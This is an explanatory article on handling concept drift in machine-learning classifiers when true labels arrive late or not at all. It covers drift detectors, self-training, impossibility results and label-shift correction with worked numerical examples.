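# Adapting a model to distribution drift when few or no labels arrive

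## What drift is, and how models keep up when labels arrive

Concept drift, or simply drift, is a change over time in the data that a machine-learning model has to handle. A spam filter, for example, is trained on old e-mails that people have marked as spam or as wanted, and it learns a rule for sorting new ones. The e-mail is the input, written X, and the mark is its label, written Y. A model that picks one label from a fixed set is a classifier. Its rule stays useful only while new e-mails resemble the old ones, which is seldom for long, because spammers reword their messages and readers change their minds about what they want. A static model, which nobody updates after its first training, tends to get worse under such changes. It is the usual baseline that an adaptation method has to beat.

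Adapting a model to drift is fairly routine when correct labels keep arriving. But the standard methods depend on those labels at several points, and many deployed models get them late or not at all.

### What can change

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Drift between two moments, 0 and 1, means that P₀(X, Y) ≠ P₁(X, Y). The joint distribution splits into factors in two ways:

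P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

P(X) is how common each input is. P(Y|X), the labelling rule, is the probability of each label for a given input. P(Y) is the proportion of each class, and P(X|Y) is how common each input is within a given class.

*A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* (Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the possible changes with a property-news reader who is looking for somewhere to live. A classifier has to separate articles on dwelling houses, which are relevant to this reader, from articles on holiday homes, which are not.

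Suppose the site gets a new editor and the writing style changes. The inputs look different, but an article on dwelling houses is as relevant as before. This is covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. It wouldn't harm a perfect model, but a real one may have learned P(Y|X) badly for inputs that were rare in its training data, so it makes more errors when those inputs become common.

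Suppose instead that a crisis brings more articles on dwelling houses and fewer on holiday homes, while the writing style and the reader's interests stay the same. In this case, called label shift, the class proportions P(Y) change but the distribution of inputs within each class, P(X|Y), does not. Label shift is natural in medicine, where diseases cause symptoms, as Souza, dos Reis and colleagues point out in *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020). Say that 90% of people with some disease have a fever, as do 10% of people without it. If one patient in ten has the disease, a patient with a fever has a 50% probability of having it. If an epidemic raises the share to three in ten, that probability rises to 79%. P(Y|X) has therefore changed too, but only because the class proportions changed, so anyone who knows the new proportions can compute the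 correction with Bayes' rule.

If the reader then buys a house and starts planning a holiday, articles about holiday homes become relevant and those about dwelling houses stop being so, though the articles themselves are the same as before. The labelling rule, P(Y|X), has changed, so the same input deserves a different label. The survey calls this "real" concept drift, and *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (2026) follows a common usage that reserves the word drift for this case. The wider sense, any change in P(X, Y), is more convenient here because in practice the changes occur together. In a simple example from Souza and colleagues, every measurement moves up two units, as might happen with a badly calibrated sensor. P(X) changes, but so does the labelling rule, since a reading that used to indicate one class now indicates another. An earlier taxonomy treated such combined changes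 as rare, but Souza and colleagues find no reason to think so, and the sensor example supports their view.

### How fast it changes

Drift also varies in how it unfolds over time. It is sudden if a chemical plant replaces a sensor with one that is calibrated differently, and incremental if the old sensor slowly wears out and the data pass through many small intermediate states. In mixing drift, examples from the new distribution slowly replace those from the old, with no intermediate states. For example, the house-hunter may lose interest in dwelling houses but return to the topic for a while before dropping it. In recurring drift, an earlier state comes back, as fashions do. A single anomalous reading is an outlier and requires no adaptation.

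The word "gradual" is ambiguous. In papers on data streams (data that arrive continuously), it mostly refers to mixing drift. In papers on domain adaptation, which adapts a model from one labelled dataset to a different, unlabelled one, it refers to incremental drift. The difference matters in practice because a model that was right yesterday is still nearly right today under incremental drift, but under mixing drift it can be entirely wrong about a growing minority of cases.

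### Updating with labels

When labels arrive, a model can adapt in a loop. It predicts a label for each new input, the true label arrives later and shows whether the prediction was right, and the model is then updated on the input and its true label. Test-then-train (or "prequential") evaluation uses the same loop to measure accuracy fairly, testing the model on each example before training on it. Cross-validation, the usual alternative, shuffles the data, which would let the model train on later examples and be tested on earlier ones.

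The simplest way to update a model is with a sliding window. The learner keeps the latest examples, say a thousand, discards the oldest whenever a new one arrives, and retrains on the rest. Widmer and Kubat (1996) built an early family of algorithms on this idea in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*. A softer version keeps all examples but gives older ones less weight, for instance by weighting an example j steps old by exp(−λj). With λ = 0.01, an example loses half its weight after about 69 steps.

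Other methods keep an ensemble of models and combine their votes. SEA, one of the first for drifting streams, trains a new classifier on each batch of data and drops the worst member once the ensemble is full. Dynamic Weighted Majority cuts a member's voting weight by a constant factor whenever that member is wrong, removes members whose weight falls below a threshold, and adds a new member whenever the ensemble's combined vote is wrong. *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu et al., 2020) notes that this last rule can add members too often. It also describes a later method, Learn++.NSE, which weights members by their recent errors and can reactivate an old one, which is useful when earlier conditions return.

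Windows and ageing weights discard the past at the same rate whether or not anything has changed. A drift detector makes the discarding conditional. In 2004 Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, proposed one of the most cited, the Drift Detection Method or DDM. After i labelled examples, let pᵢ be the share of mistakes so far and sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i) its standard deviation. While the data stay the same, pᵢ should fall as the model learns. DDM stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when pᵢ + sᵢ was lowest, and then applies two thresholds:

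- warning, when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 2·s_min
- drift, when pᵢ + sᵢ ≥ p_min + 3·s_min

When the error reaches the drift level, DDM replaces the old model with a new one trained on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error falls back after a warning, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

Suppose a model has made 100 mistakes in its first 1,000 predictions, its lowest error rate so far, and the data then change so that it is wrong half the time. DDM reaches the warning level after about 25 more labelled examples and the drift level after about 50. This is quick, but the new model has only about 25 examples to start from.

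The first tests of DDM used artificial data in which the true rule changed at known points, with 1,000 examples for each version of the rule. In one dataset, the change reversed every label. A decision tree without detection ended with an error rate of 49%, close to chance, because it had trained on contradictory examples. With DDM, its error was 8.1%. A perceptron, a simple linear model, gained little from detection and did slightly worse with it on some datasets. The only test on real data where drift might be expected used 45,312 half-hourly records from the New South Wales electricity market to predict whether the price would move above or below its recent average. On the last day of data, a tree trained on the whole history had an error of 18.7%, and one trained on the segment that DDM selected had an error of 10.4%. An exhaustive search for the best training segment did no better, even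 though it used the test labels. The result is good evidence that DDM chose sensible training data but weaker evidence that it detected drift, because nobody knows when, or whether, drift occurred in those records.

### Forgetting and lag

Each of these methods has a setting for how much past data to keep, and no value suits all conditions. A short window follows a change quickly but trains the model on few examples, which makes it more sensitive to noise and less accurate when the data is stable. A longer window improves accuracy in stable periods but slows the response to a change. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) makes the choice easier by testing every split of the window into an older and a newer part. It drops the older part when the averages of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, but it still needs enough new examples to detect the difference.

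How well a model keeps up with drift also depends on its type. *On-device edge learning for IoT data streams* (Lourenço, Rodrigo and colleagues, 2025) contrasts neural networks with decision trees. No weight in a network is fixed, so training on new data easily overwrites what the network learned earlier, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. Trees have the opposite weakness. As a tree grows, its lower branches stay tied to the regions that the upper ones marked out, so it adapts slowly unless the algorithm prunes it. Forgetting is useful after a permanent change in the labelling rule, but harmful when the old state returns or when the change affected only a small part of the inputs.

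### Where the labels enter

All of this assumes a steady supply of true labels, and the methods use them in different places.

| Method | Step that needs the true label | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Test-then-train evaluation | Comparing each prediction with the answer | Nobody can measure accuracy |
| Sliding window, ageing weights | Retraining on recent pairs of input and label | The window holds inputs with nothing to learn from them |
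| Ensembles (SEA, Dynamic Weighted Majority) | Training new members and scoring old ones | Membership and voting weights freeze |
| Error-rate detectors (DDM) | Counting mistakes | No alarm is possible |

Some detectors avoid the last problem by comparing old inputs with new ones. They can detect a change in P(X), but *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) collects evidence that they miss changes in the labelling rule unless the inputs also shift. Even a correct alarm doesn't determine how to repair the model, because the same inputs are compatible with more than one labelling rule.

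### How labels go missing

Sometimes labels arrive by themselves, as when a shop forecasts food sales and learns the true figure at the next time step. But as Gama and colleagues note in their survey when discussing personal assistants, there is little need for a model to predict an answer that is easy to get, so the useful applications often have poor feedback.

Labelling can be slow and expensive. When people mark tweets by hand as positive or negative about a political party, only a small part of the stream ever gets a label. Other labels arrive late, as when a bank predicts bankruptcy within a year and has to wait the year to check the prediction. Some labels are never observed. The true fuel flow rate into an industrial boiler that burns mixed fuel is unavailable, and engineers can only estimate it afterwards from the historical record. *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) notes that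 adaptive methods still tend to rely on labels arriving together with the inputs, which rarely happens in production.

The delay between an input and its label is called verification latency. Gomes, Grzenda and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Semi-Supervised Learning for Delayed Partially Labelled Data Streams*, define it as V = T(y) − T(x), where T(x) is when the input becomes available and T(y) is when its label does. An input that never gets a label has V = ∞. *Stream-based Active Learning with Verification Latency in Non-stationary Environments* (2022) distinguishes null latency (the label comes at once), intermediate latency (it comes after a finite delay) and extreme latency (it never comes). Many real streams combine the last two, with some labels late and the rest missing, and Gomes and colleagues found that researchers had barely explored this combination. The hardest case is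 a stream with labels only at the very beginning, where nobody can confidently check during operation how well a method is adapting.

Even if every label eventually arrives, the delay can cause harm. *DT-GOL* (2026), a study of online learning with late labels, gives an example in which each label arrives 500 steps late and drift begins at step 5,000. Until step 5,500, every label that arrives belongs to an input from before the drift. A model that updates on these labels keeps fitting the old rule while the inputs it is predicting follow the new one. An error-rate detector finds nothing unusual because it is scoring old predictions. *DT-GOL* calls this period the blind adaptation zone. If drift recurs at intervals shorter than the delay, every label is out of date when it arrives.

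When a person can label some examples on request, active learning helps by choosing the few whose labels would be most useful and sending only those to the person. But the person may respond slowly, and if the data drifts in the meantime, the chosen examples may be out of date.

### Learning from one's own predictions

The other common approach is self-training, which retrains a model on its own predictions. A prediction used in place of a true label is called a pseudo-label. In the basic version, a model trained on labelled data predicts labels for a batch of new, unlabelled inputs. The algorithm trains the next model on all of these pseudo-labels, or only the more confident ones, as if they were true. That model then labels the next batch, and the process repeats.

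Self-training's pseudo-labels can replace the missing labels for retraining, but not for counting mistakes. A model scored against its own predictions always has an error rate of zero, so DDM would never raise an alarm. Self-training also has no step that removes a mistake once the model has made it. If the model classifies a new kind of spam as wanted mail, the next model trains on that label and may repeat the mistake with more confidence. This is called self-reinforcing error, or confirmation bias. At its worst, it ends in collapse, where the model assigns nearly everything to a few classes and does worse than the static model.

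## Two streams with the same inputs and different labels

A drift detector that has no labels can still compare inputs. It uses a two-sample test to check whether a sample from a period when the model worked well (the reference window) and one from recent use (the detection window) could have come from the same distribution. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, 2025) defines the goal as deciding whether P_R(x) = P_D(x), which does not involve labels. Some detectors run the same kind of test on the model's outputs, such as its predicted probabilities. That leaves fewer numbers to compare, but the model computes its outputs from the inputs, so they carry no new information about the true labels.

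Adapting the model also requires the new labelling rule, which the inputs alone do not determine.

### One alarm, two possible repairs

Suppose a model classifies a single measurement, x. In the training data, x is uniformly distributed on [0, 1]. The label is 0 below 0.5 and 1 above it, and the model has learned this boundary exactly. Later, the inputs become uniform on [0.3, 1.3].

In stream A, the true boundary stays at 0.5, so this is covariate shift and the old model still labels every input correctly. In stream B, the true boundary moves to 0.8, as if the sensor had started to read 0.3 too high. The old model now mislabels every input between 0.5 and 0.8, or 30% of all inputs.

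A detector gets the same inputs in both streams. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for instance, measures the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the two windows, and the true gap is 0.3 in both streams. With 200 inputs in each window, chance would produce a gap above 0.195 only about once in 1,000 tests, so an alarm is almost certain. But the right response is to leave the model alone in stream A and move its boundary by 0.3 in stream B.

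| Boundary after the shift | Error in stream A | Error in stream B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no update) | 0% | 30% |
| 0.65 (compromise) | 15% | 15% |
| 0.8 (boundary moves with the inputs) | 30% | 0% |

No algorithm can beat the compromise in both streams. For any input between 0.5 and 0.8, the two streams have opposite labels, so any answer a classifier gives is wrong in one of them. Its two error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them is 15% or more. Collecting more unlabelled data doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of P(X), which is the same in both streams.

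Self-training doesn't help either. The old model gives the pseudo-label 1 to everything above 0.5, and a new model trained on these pseudo-labels puts its boundary at 0.5 again. That boundary is correct in stream A but wrong in stream B.

If A and B are the only possibilities, one true label for any input between 0.5 and 0.8 is enough to tell them apart. Each randomly chosen input has a 70% chance of falling outside that region, so ten labels all miss it with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. A reliable estimate of the class proportions would also distinguish the streams, since class 1 makes up 80% of stream A and 50% of stream B. Real problems need more labels than this, because the boundary could be anywhere and some labels are wrong. The later sections on Android malware and satellite images show how much a few labels helped in practice.

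Which inputs get labels also matters. Uncertainty sampling, a common form of active learning, requests labels where the model is least sure, usually near its boundary. Krempl and Spiliopoulou (2013), in *Learning from Evolving Feature and Label Streams*, show how this can fail under drift. If the labelling rule changes far from the boundary, the learner never samples that region, so it never detects the error. They call this self lock-in and propose taking some of the labels from the whole range of inputs. In the example here, uncertainty sampling would work well because the disputed region starts at the old boundary, but it would fail if the rule changed only for inputs above 1.

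### What can be proved

The example is artificial, but the difficulty it shows is general. In *Change with Delayed Labeling*, Žliobaitė (2010) asked when a change can be detected before its labels arrive. According to Krempl and Spiliopoulou's summary, it can be detected from unlabelled data if the change in P(X) is related to a change in P(Y|X). The detector raises a false alarm when only P(X) changes, and misses the drift when only P(Y|X) changes.

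Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied adaptation itself. Their learner gets labelled examples from an old distribution and unlabelled inputs from a new one. It succeeds if, with high probability, its error on the new distribution is within a small amount ε of the best that its class of models can achieve. They examined three assumptions that researchers often make:

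- The old and new inputs have similar distributions.
- Some single classifier in the class has a low error on both the old and the new data.
- The labelling rule is the same before and after (covariate shift).

No algorithm is guaranteed to succeed under covariate shift plus just one of the other two assumptions. One of the paper's examples shows why covariate shift helps so little. Suppose the old inputs lie at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on, all with label 0, and the new inputs lie at 0, 0.02, 0.04 and so on, all with label 1. No input has two different labels, so the labelling rule has not changed. The two sets of inputs are also spread over the line in almost the same way. Yet a boundary that fits the old data gets nearly every new input wrong.

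Real labels seldom alternate like this. But covariate shift is an assumption about each input separately, so it doesn't help predict the labels of unfamiliar inputs unless similar inputs tend to have the same label. Stream A has a mild form of this problem, because about 30% of its new inputs are above 1, where there was no training data. The old model labels them correctly only because there happens to be a single boundary.

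Stream A satisfies the second and third assumptions, and stream B satisfies neither. Ben-David and colleagues measure the second with λ, the lowest sum of old error and new error that any one classifier in the class can reach. For classifiers with a single boundary, λ is 0 in stream A and 0.3 in stream B. Without labels from the new distribution, nobody can compute λ or check that the labelling rule has stayed the same.

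The same authors constructed pairs of tasks similar to the two streams when they studied reweighting, a popular method that gives more weight to old labelled examples that resemble the new inputs. The tasks in each pair look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result in one and badly damages it in the other.

Unlabelled inputs can still provably help, provided that some assumption connects them to the labels. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, found that even under very strong assumptions, the total number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the set of possible inputs grows. In some settings, though, most of those examples can be unlabelled inputs from the new distribution, which are usually much cheaper than labelled ones.

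### Accuracy without labels

A more modest aim is to estimate how accurate the old model still is, which would at least show whether it needs repair. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) proved that, in general, identifying the accuracy is as hard as identifying the best possible predictor, so every method for estimating it relies on assumptions about the shift, whether stated or not. In the example, an engineer who knew the old model's accuracy would also know the correct boundary, because the accuracy is 100% on stream A and 70% on stream B.

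Garg and colleagues also proposed a practical estimator, Average Thresholded Confidence. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old labelled examples above it equals the model's accuracy on those examples. The estimated accuracy on new data is then the share of new inputs above the same threshold. Suppose the model was right on 90% of the old examples, and 90% of all the old examples had a confidence above 0.7. The threshold is then 0.7, and if 75% of the new inputs exceed it, the estimated accuracy is 75%. Across several kinds of image corruption and other shifts, the estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

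This works when a model becomes less confident on the inputs it gets wrong, which doesn't happen in stream B. If the model's confidence grows with distance from its boundary, its average confidence rises after the shift, because most new inputs lie further from 0.5 than the old ones did. The estimated accuracy would be 100% in both streams, but the true accuracy in stream B would be 70%.

The engineer also cannot check whether an update helped. Suppose they respond to the alarm by moving the boundary to 0.8. Accuracy rises from 70% to 100% in stream B and falls from 100% to 70% in stream A, but the recorded inputs and predictions are the same in both. Testing the update on old labelled data would be misleading, because the new boundary gets only 70% of those examples right in either case. An engineer who trusted that test would reject the update even in stream B, where it is correct.

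The problem extends to every setting that developers normally tune on a labelled validation set, such as window length or the confidence threshold for pseudo-labels. Researchers who test an adaptation method usually have the true labels and withhold them from the model, so they can report that the method worked, but someone who uses it on an unlabelled stream can't confirm that it is still working.

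### Missed changes and false alarms

Detecting drift is easier than repairing the model, but it isn't reliable either. If the inputs stay uniform on [0, 1] while the boundary moves from 0.5 to 0.8, the old model's error rises from 0% to 30% and P(X) doesn't change. Tan and colleagues state that no method can detect such a change without labels. The taxonomy that treated combined changes as rare also listed this kind of drift among the easier ones. Souza and colleagues dispute that classification for the same reason.

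*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) describes a less extreme case of simulated drift in a mental-health setting, where true outcomes can take months or years to arrive. The classifier's precision (the share of its positive predictions that were correct) fell from 0.78 to below 0.70, and none of the label-free monitors gave a reliable signal. One monitor raised occasional alarms, but it tested 22 features at every step, so chance would be expected to trigger some alarms. Its alarms started before the drift did and were unrelated to the drift's size.

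When labels came at once, a detector that used them raised an alarm soon after precision began to fall. With a delay of one week, the alarm came several steps late. With realistic delays for mental-health outcomes, it never came during the simulation. A delay in labels can postpone detection by the same number of samples. In *What Changed?* (2026), a detector with separate tests for the inputs and the labelling rule found a change of rule after 1,300 samples when labels were immediate, 2,300 when they arrived 1,000 samples late, and 3,300 when they arrived 2,000 samples late. The delay did not affect its detection of input drift, which needs no labels.

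False alarms are the opposite problem. Many input distributions change constantly in ways that do not affect the model's performance, and a detector that monitors more features finds more of these changes. Each alarm may lead someone to pay for labels when nothing is wrong, and people who receive too many false alarms stop acting on them.

### Detectors that take the model into account

One way to reduce false alarms is to ignore changes far from the model's decision boundary. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) proposes a detector, MD3, that monitors only the margin, the region where the model is uncertain. A support vector machine separates two classes with a boundary w·x + b = 0, and its margin contains the inputs with |w·x + b| ≤ 1. For models without a built-in margin, such as decision trees, MD3 trains several on different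 subsets of the features and counts the inputs on which they strongly disagree.

Margin density is the share of inputs that fall in the margin. MD3 measures the density's normal value and standard deviation σ on the training data, and flags possible drift when the current density differs from normal by more than θ·σ, with θ = 2 in the experiments. It then requests a batch of labels. If the model's accuracy on this batch has fallen, MD3 retrains the model on the new labels. Otherwise it discards them.

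In one of their tests on artificial data, the inputs moved away from the boundary and the error did not change. The Hellinger distance, which measures how much two distributions differ and here runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.58, so a detector based on it would have raised a false alarm. The margin density hardly changed. When the inputs moved the same amount towards the boundary, the Hellinger distance again rose by 0.58, but the margin density of the support vector machine rose by 0.42 and its error by 5 percentage points.

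They then induced drift in six standard datasets by shuffling some of the features for one class halfway through. When they shuffled the least informative quarter of the features, accuracy barely changed, but the Hellinger detector still raised 12 alarms across the six datasets, while MD3 raised none. Both detectors caught the drift in all six datasets when they shuffled the most informative quarter instead.

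On four cybersecurity datasets, including spam and phishing, MD3 kept accuracy within about one percentage point, on average, of a detector that used every label. It requested labels for about 11% of each stream, compared with 19% for the Hellinger detector. MD3 reduces the number of labels needed by determining when to request them, but the model still relearns from true labels.

MD3 can also miss harmful drift because it ignores everything outside the margin. In another artificial test, all the features moved at once, far enough to carry inputs across the boundary without leaving more of them near it. The error rose by 50 percentage points, but the margin density changed by 0.05 or less. Sethi and Kantardzic consider such drift rare in practice, though it may be more common with physical sensors, since a single calibration fault can move every reading. In our two streams, a margin from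 0.4 to 0.6 contains 20% of the inputs both before and after the shift, so MD3 raises no alarm in either stream. It correctly ignores the harmless shift in A but misses the 30% error in B.

*STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses a second model instead of a margin. The main model, called the teacher, learns from labelled data, and a student model then learns to imitate the teacher's predictions on the same inputs. During use, the detector counts how often the two disagree and raises an alarm when disagreement rises clearly above its earlier level. The hypothesis is that the student imitates the teacher well on familiar data and less well when the data drifts. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues) also uses disagreement between models. It measures the normal rate of disagreement on held-out data from before deployment, then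 compares the rate on new inputs with that baseline.

In tests on 19 data streams, STUDD used fewer labels than the three other label-free detectors but had the worst average rank for predictive performance. On one stream, which tracked demand for rental bikes, it raised no alarms. It scored 0.02 on Cohen's kappa (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), the same as the static model. A detector with access to all labels scored 0.31.

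The label-free detector with the best predictive performance monitored each input feature separately, but its performance is weak evidence that its alarms were accurate. Every alarm in these tests brought a new batch of true labels, so a detector with many false alarms could do well just by collecting more labels. On a stream of poker hands, this detector raised alarms so often that it used labels for 99% of the data. Its kappa was 0.60, the same as that of a model retrained at fixed intervals. STUDD used labels for 2% of that stream and scored 0.27, against 0.15 for the static model.

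Margins and disagreement rates can show which input changes are more likely to matter for a particular model. They can't distinguish stream A from stream B, because both measures are computed from inputs alone.

### Using the path of the drift

The inputs that arrive between two windows sometimes contain information that the windows themselves lack. Souza and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that form separate clouds of points and slowly swap places. The clouds look almost the same in the first and last of five snapshots, but the classes have switched. A detector that compares only these two snapshots detects no change, and a static model gets nearly everything wrong on the last one. With the three snapshots in between, one can follow each cloud along its path and carry its label with it.

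This works only if the drift is incremental, the snapshots are close enough together that nobody mistakes one cloud for the other, and the clouds stay visibly separate. If the inputs in the two-stream example slid slowly from [0, 1] to [0.3, 1.3], the intermediate steps would not help, because uniform inputs leave no gap between the classes to follow. The section on typing rhythms and weather covers algorithms that track clusters this way.

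Krempl and Spiliopoulou describe a different use of history, called drift mining, which involves learning from old labelled data how changes in P(X) and P(Y|X) have gone together. If the boundary had always moved with the inputs during earlier shifts, one could reasonably assume stream B and update the model before any new label arrived. Doing so relies on the next drift following the same pattern.

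A third approach tries to undo the drift in the inputs and leaves the model unchanged. In *Unsupervised Unlearning of Concept Drift with Autoencoders*, Artelt, Malialis and colleagues (2022) trained an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an input and reconstructs it, on data from before the drift. Such a network reconstructs familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones poorly. After the drift, they learned a simple transformation that made the new inputs easier for the autoencoder to reconstruct, with a penalty for changing the inputs too much. They then fed the transformed inputs to the old classifier.

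The learned transformation was tested on images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4, with drift created by blanking the upper half of every image. The drift reduced the classifier's accuracy from 0.98 to 0.68. The transformation, which needs no labels, raised it to 0.77, while retraining with labels raised it to 0.93. Little of that 0.09 gain was due to the transformation itself, since simply feeding the classifier the autoencoder's reconstructions gave 0.74, and results varied between test runs by more than the 0.03 difference.

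A second test simulated faulty pressure sensors in a water network, where 31 models each predicted the pressure at one point. The median R², a measure of fit for which 1 is perfect, fell from 0.93 to about 0.85 and recovered to about 0.87. These figures exclude 62 of the 200 simulated faults, in which the method failed to improve the reconstruction, so they probably overstate how well it works.

Artelt and colleagues note that the method can learn nothing useful if the drift does not increase the reconstruction error. They recommend it for sensor faults but not for real changes in water demand, which require updating the models themselves. Someone who knows what caused the drift has to make that choice. In the two-stream example, the obvious transformation would subtract 0.3 from every input so that the inputs fill [0, 1] again. This would fully repair the model in stream B, where the sensor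 is at fault, but cause a 30% error in stream A, where nothing was wrong.

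## Changing class proportions: a drift that can be corrected without labels

The two streams in the last section were impossible to tell apart because nothing connected the new inputs to the new labels. Under label shift, the class proportions change but each class looks the same as before. This connects the inputs to the labels, so we can work out both the new proportions and the correction to the model from unlabelled inputs.

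Disease diagnosis is the usual example. Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on records in which half the patients are sick. On other labelled records from the same period, the classifier flags 90% of the sick patients (its true positive rate) and 20% of the healthy ones (its false positive rate), so it flags 55% of all patients. Some months later it flags only 41%. Nobody has confirmed the new diagnoses, but the disease still causes the same symptoms.

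### Estimating the new prevalence

Let π be the share of new patients who are sick. If the two rates still hold, the flagged share is 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π). Setting this to 0.41 gives

π = (0.41 − 0.2) / (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.30

The same calculation works for any number of classes. Entry (i, j) of the confusion matrix C is the fraction of inputs from class j that the classifier assigns to class i. Each prediction depends only on the input, and under label shift the inputs within a class have the same distribution as before, so C stays the same. If μ lists the shares of new inputs that the classifier assigns to each class and q lists the true proportions, then μ = Cq, so q = C⁻¹μ.

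Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, proved that this estimate approaches the true proportions as the data grow, on three conditions:

- P(X|Y) has not changed.
- Every class in the new data also appeared in the training data.
- C is invertible, which for two classes means that the true and false positive rates differ.

The idea is much older than their paper, and they trace a forerunner to a 1966 study of screening tests in epidemiology.

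The method works even if the classifier is biased or inaccurate, because the calculation accounts for its errors. But a weak classifier makes the estimate noisy, because the formula divides any sampling error by the gap between the two rates. With 1,000 new patients, the standard error of the estimated prevalence is about 2 percentage points in the example, but it would be about 16 points if the rates were 0.55 and 0.45.

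The formula can give an impossible prevalence, such as −7% if the classifier flagged 15% of patients. A slightly negative value can be due to chance, but a very negative one means that the rates have changed.

### Correcting the scores

Many classifiers also give each patient a score, the estimated probability of being sick. As in the earlier fever example, that probability depends on the prevalence, and Bayes' rule gives the correction:

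P_new(y|x) ∝ P_old(y|x) · q(y)/p(y)

where p(y) is the old proportion of class y and q(y) the new one. A patient with a score of 0.60 has odds of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5. The correction multiplies the odds by (0.30/0.50)/(0.70/0.50), or about 0.43, which gives odds of 0.64 and a corrected score of about 0.39. For a hospital that flags everyone above 0.5, this amounts to raising the cutoff on the original scores to 0.7. Lipton and colleagues instead retrain the classifier on the old labelled data with the weights q(y)/p(y), here 0.6 for each sick patient and 1.4 for each healthy one.

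In 2002, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, described the confusion-matrix method as the standard procedure and proposed a second one. It is a case of expectation-maximisation (EM), a general technique for fitting a model when some of the data are unobserved, as the labels are here. It estimates the proportions from the scores:

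1. Start with the class proportions in the training data.
2. Correct every original score for the current proportions, using the formula above.
3. Average the corrected scores to get new proportions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the proportions settle.

To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the classifier gives only two scores. At 50% prevalence, the probability of being sick is 0.82 for a flagged patient and 0.11 for an unflagged one. With 41% of patients flagged, the average score is 0.40, so the first round lowers the estimated prevalence from 50% to 40%. The next rounds give 35%, 33% and 32%, and the estimate settles at 30%, the same answer as before.

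Like self-training, EM uses the model's own predictions in each round, but it updates only the class proportions. Step 2 always starts from the original scores, so a wrong score in one round doesn't become a training label for the next.

EM needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 80% of patients with a score of 0.8 are sick. Suppose an overconfident classifier flags the same patients but gives them 0.99 and everyone else 0.01. EM then estimates that 41% of patients are sick, because scores this extreme imply that almost none of the flagged patients are false alarms. The confusion-matrix method still gives 30%, since it uses measured error rates.

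Saerens and colleagues tested both methods on three medical datasets. They trained neural networks on 50 cases from each class, then removed cases from the test data until the smaller class made up 20%.

| Accuracy (%) | No correction | Confusion matrix | EM | True proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 67.4 | 74.4 | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Breast cancer | 91.3 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Liver disorders | 68.0 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 79.1 |

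Both corrections achieved most of the accuracy gain that the true class proportions would have given. However, accuracy overstates how well they worked, because always predicting the larger class would have scored 80%, more than any classifier scored on diabetes or liver disorders. The researchers also created the change in proportions themselves by removing cases from one class, so label shift was guaranteed.

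Correcting scores when the class proportions haven't changed can do slight harm, so Saerens and colleagues added a statistical test for whether they have. On artificial data, the test was significant in all ten runs at each of eight changed prevalences and in none of the ten runs without a change. Lipton and colleagues test whether the distribution of the predictions has changed, which under their conditions happens exactly when the class proportions change.

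### When the disease changes its appearance

Suppose the prevalence is still 50%, but the disease has become milder and the true positive rate has fallen to 0.6. The classifier flags 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 40% of patients. The hospital still assumes the old rate of 0.9, so it estimates a prevalence of (0.4 − 0.2)/(0.9 − 0.2), or about 29%.

Of every 1,000 patients, 500 are sick, and the classifier misses 200 of them, more than it did before the drift. The correction multiplies each patient's estimated odds of being sick by 0.4, which raises the cutoff on the original scores from 0.5 to 0.71. The classifier then also misses any sick patient who scored between those values.

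Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old labelled examples to the estimated class proportions, then comparing their inputs with the new ones. If the two sets differ by more than chance would explain, label shift is a poor description of what happened. This check catches many failures, since a milder disease will often produce combinations of symptoms that were rare in the old data.

The check can't detect all of them. Suppose three in seven sick patients now have the same symptoms as healthy people, and the other four still have the disease's old symptoms. The true positive rate is then (4/7) × 0.9 + (3/7) × 0.2 = 0.6, as above. The inputs as a whole are identical to those from a population with the old symptoms and a prevalence of 29%, so the check passes. But the most accurate cutoff is 0.5 for the population with changed symptoms and 0.71 for the one with the old symptoms.

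The old model assigns 80% of the new inputs to class 1 in both stream A and stream B, so the formula gives 80% for both, which is right only for A.

A few labels would help here. If the hospital confirmed 30 cases by another test, the classifier would have flagged about 27 of them at the old rate but only about 18 at the new one.

Some methods weaken the assumption that the appearance of each class stays fixed. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* treats each class as a mixture of hidden subclasses whose proportions can change. If the sick include mild and severe cases, a rise in the share of mild cases changes how the class looks overall, but each subclass looks the same as before. The method would therefore cover a disease that becomes milder on average, provided that the training data already included mild cases and that these look different from healthy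 people.

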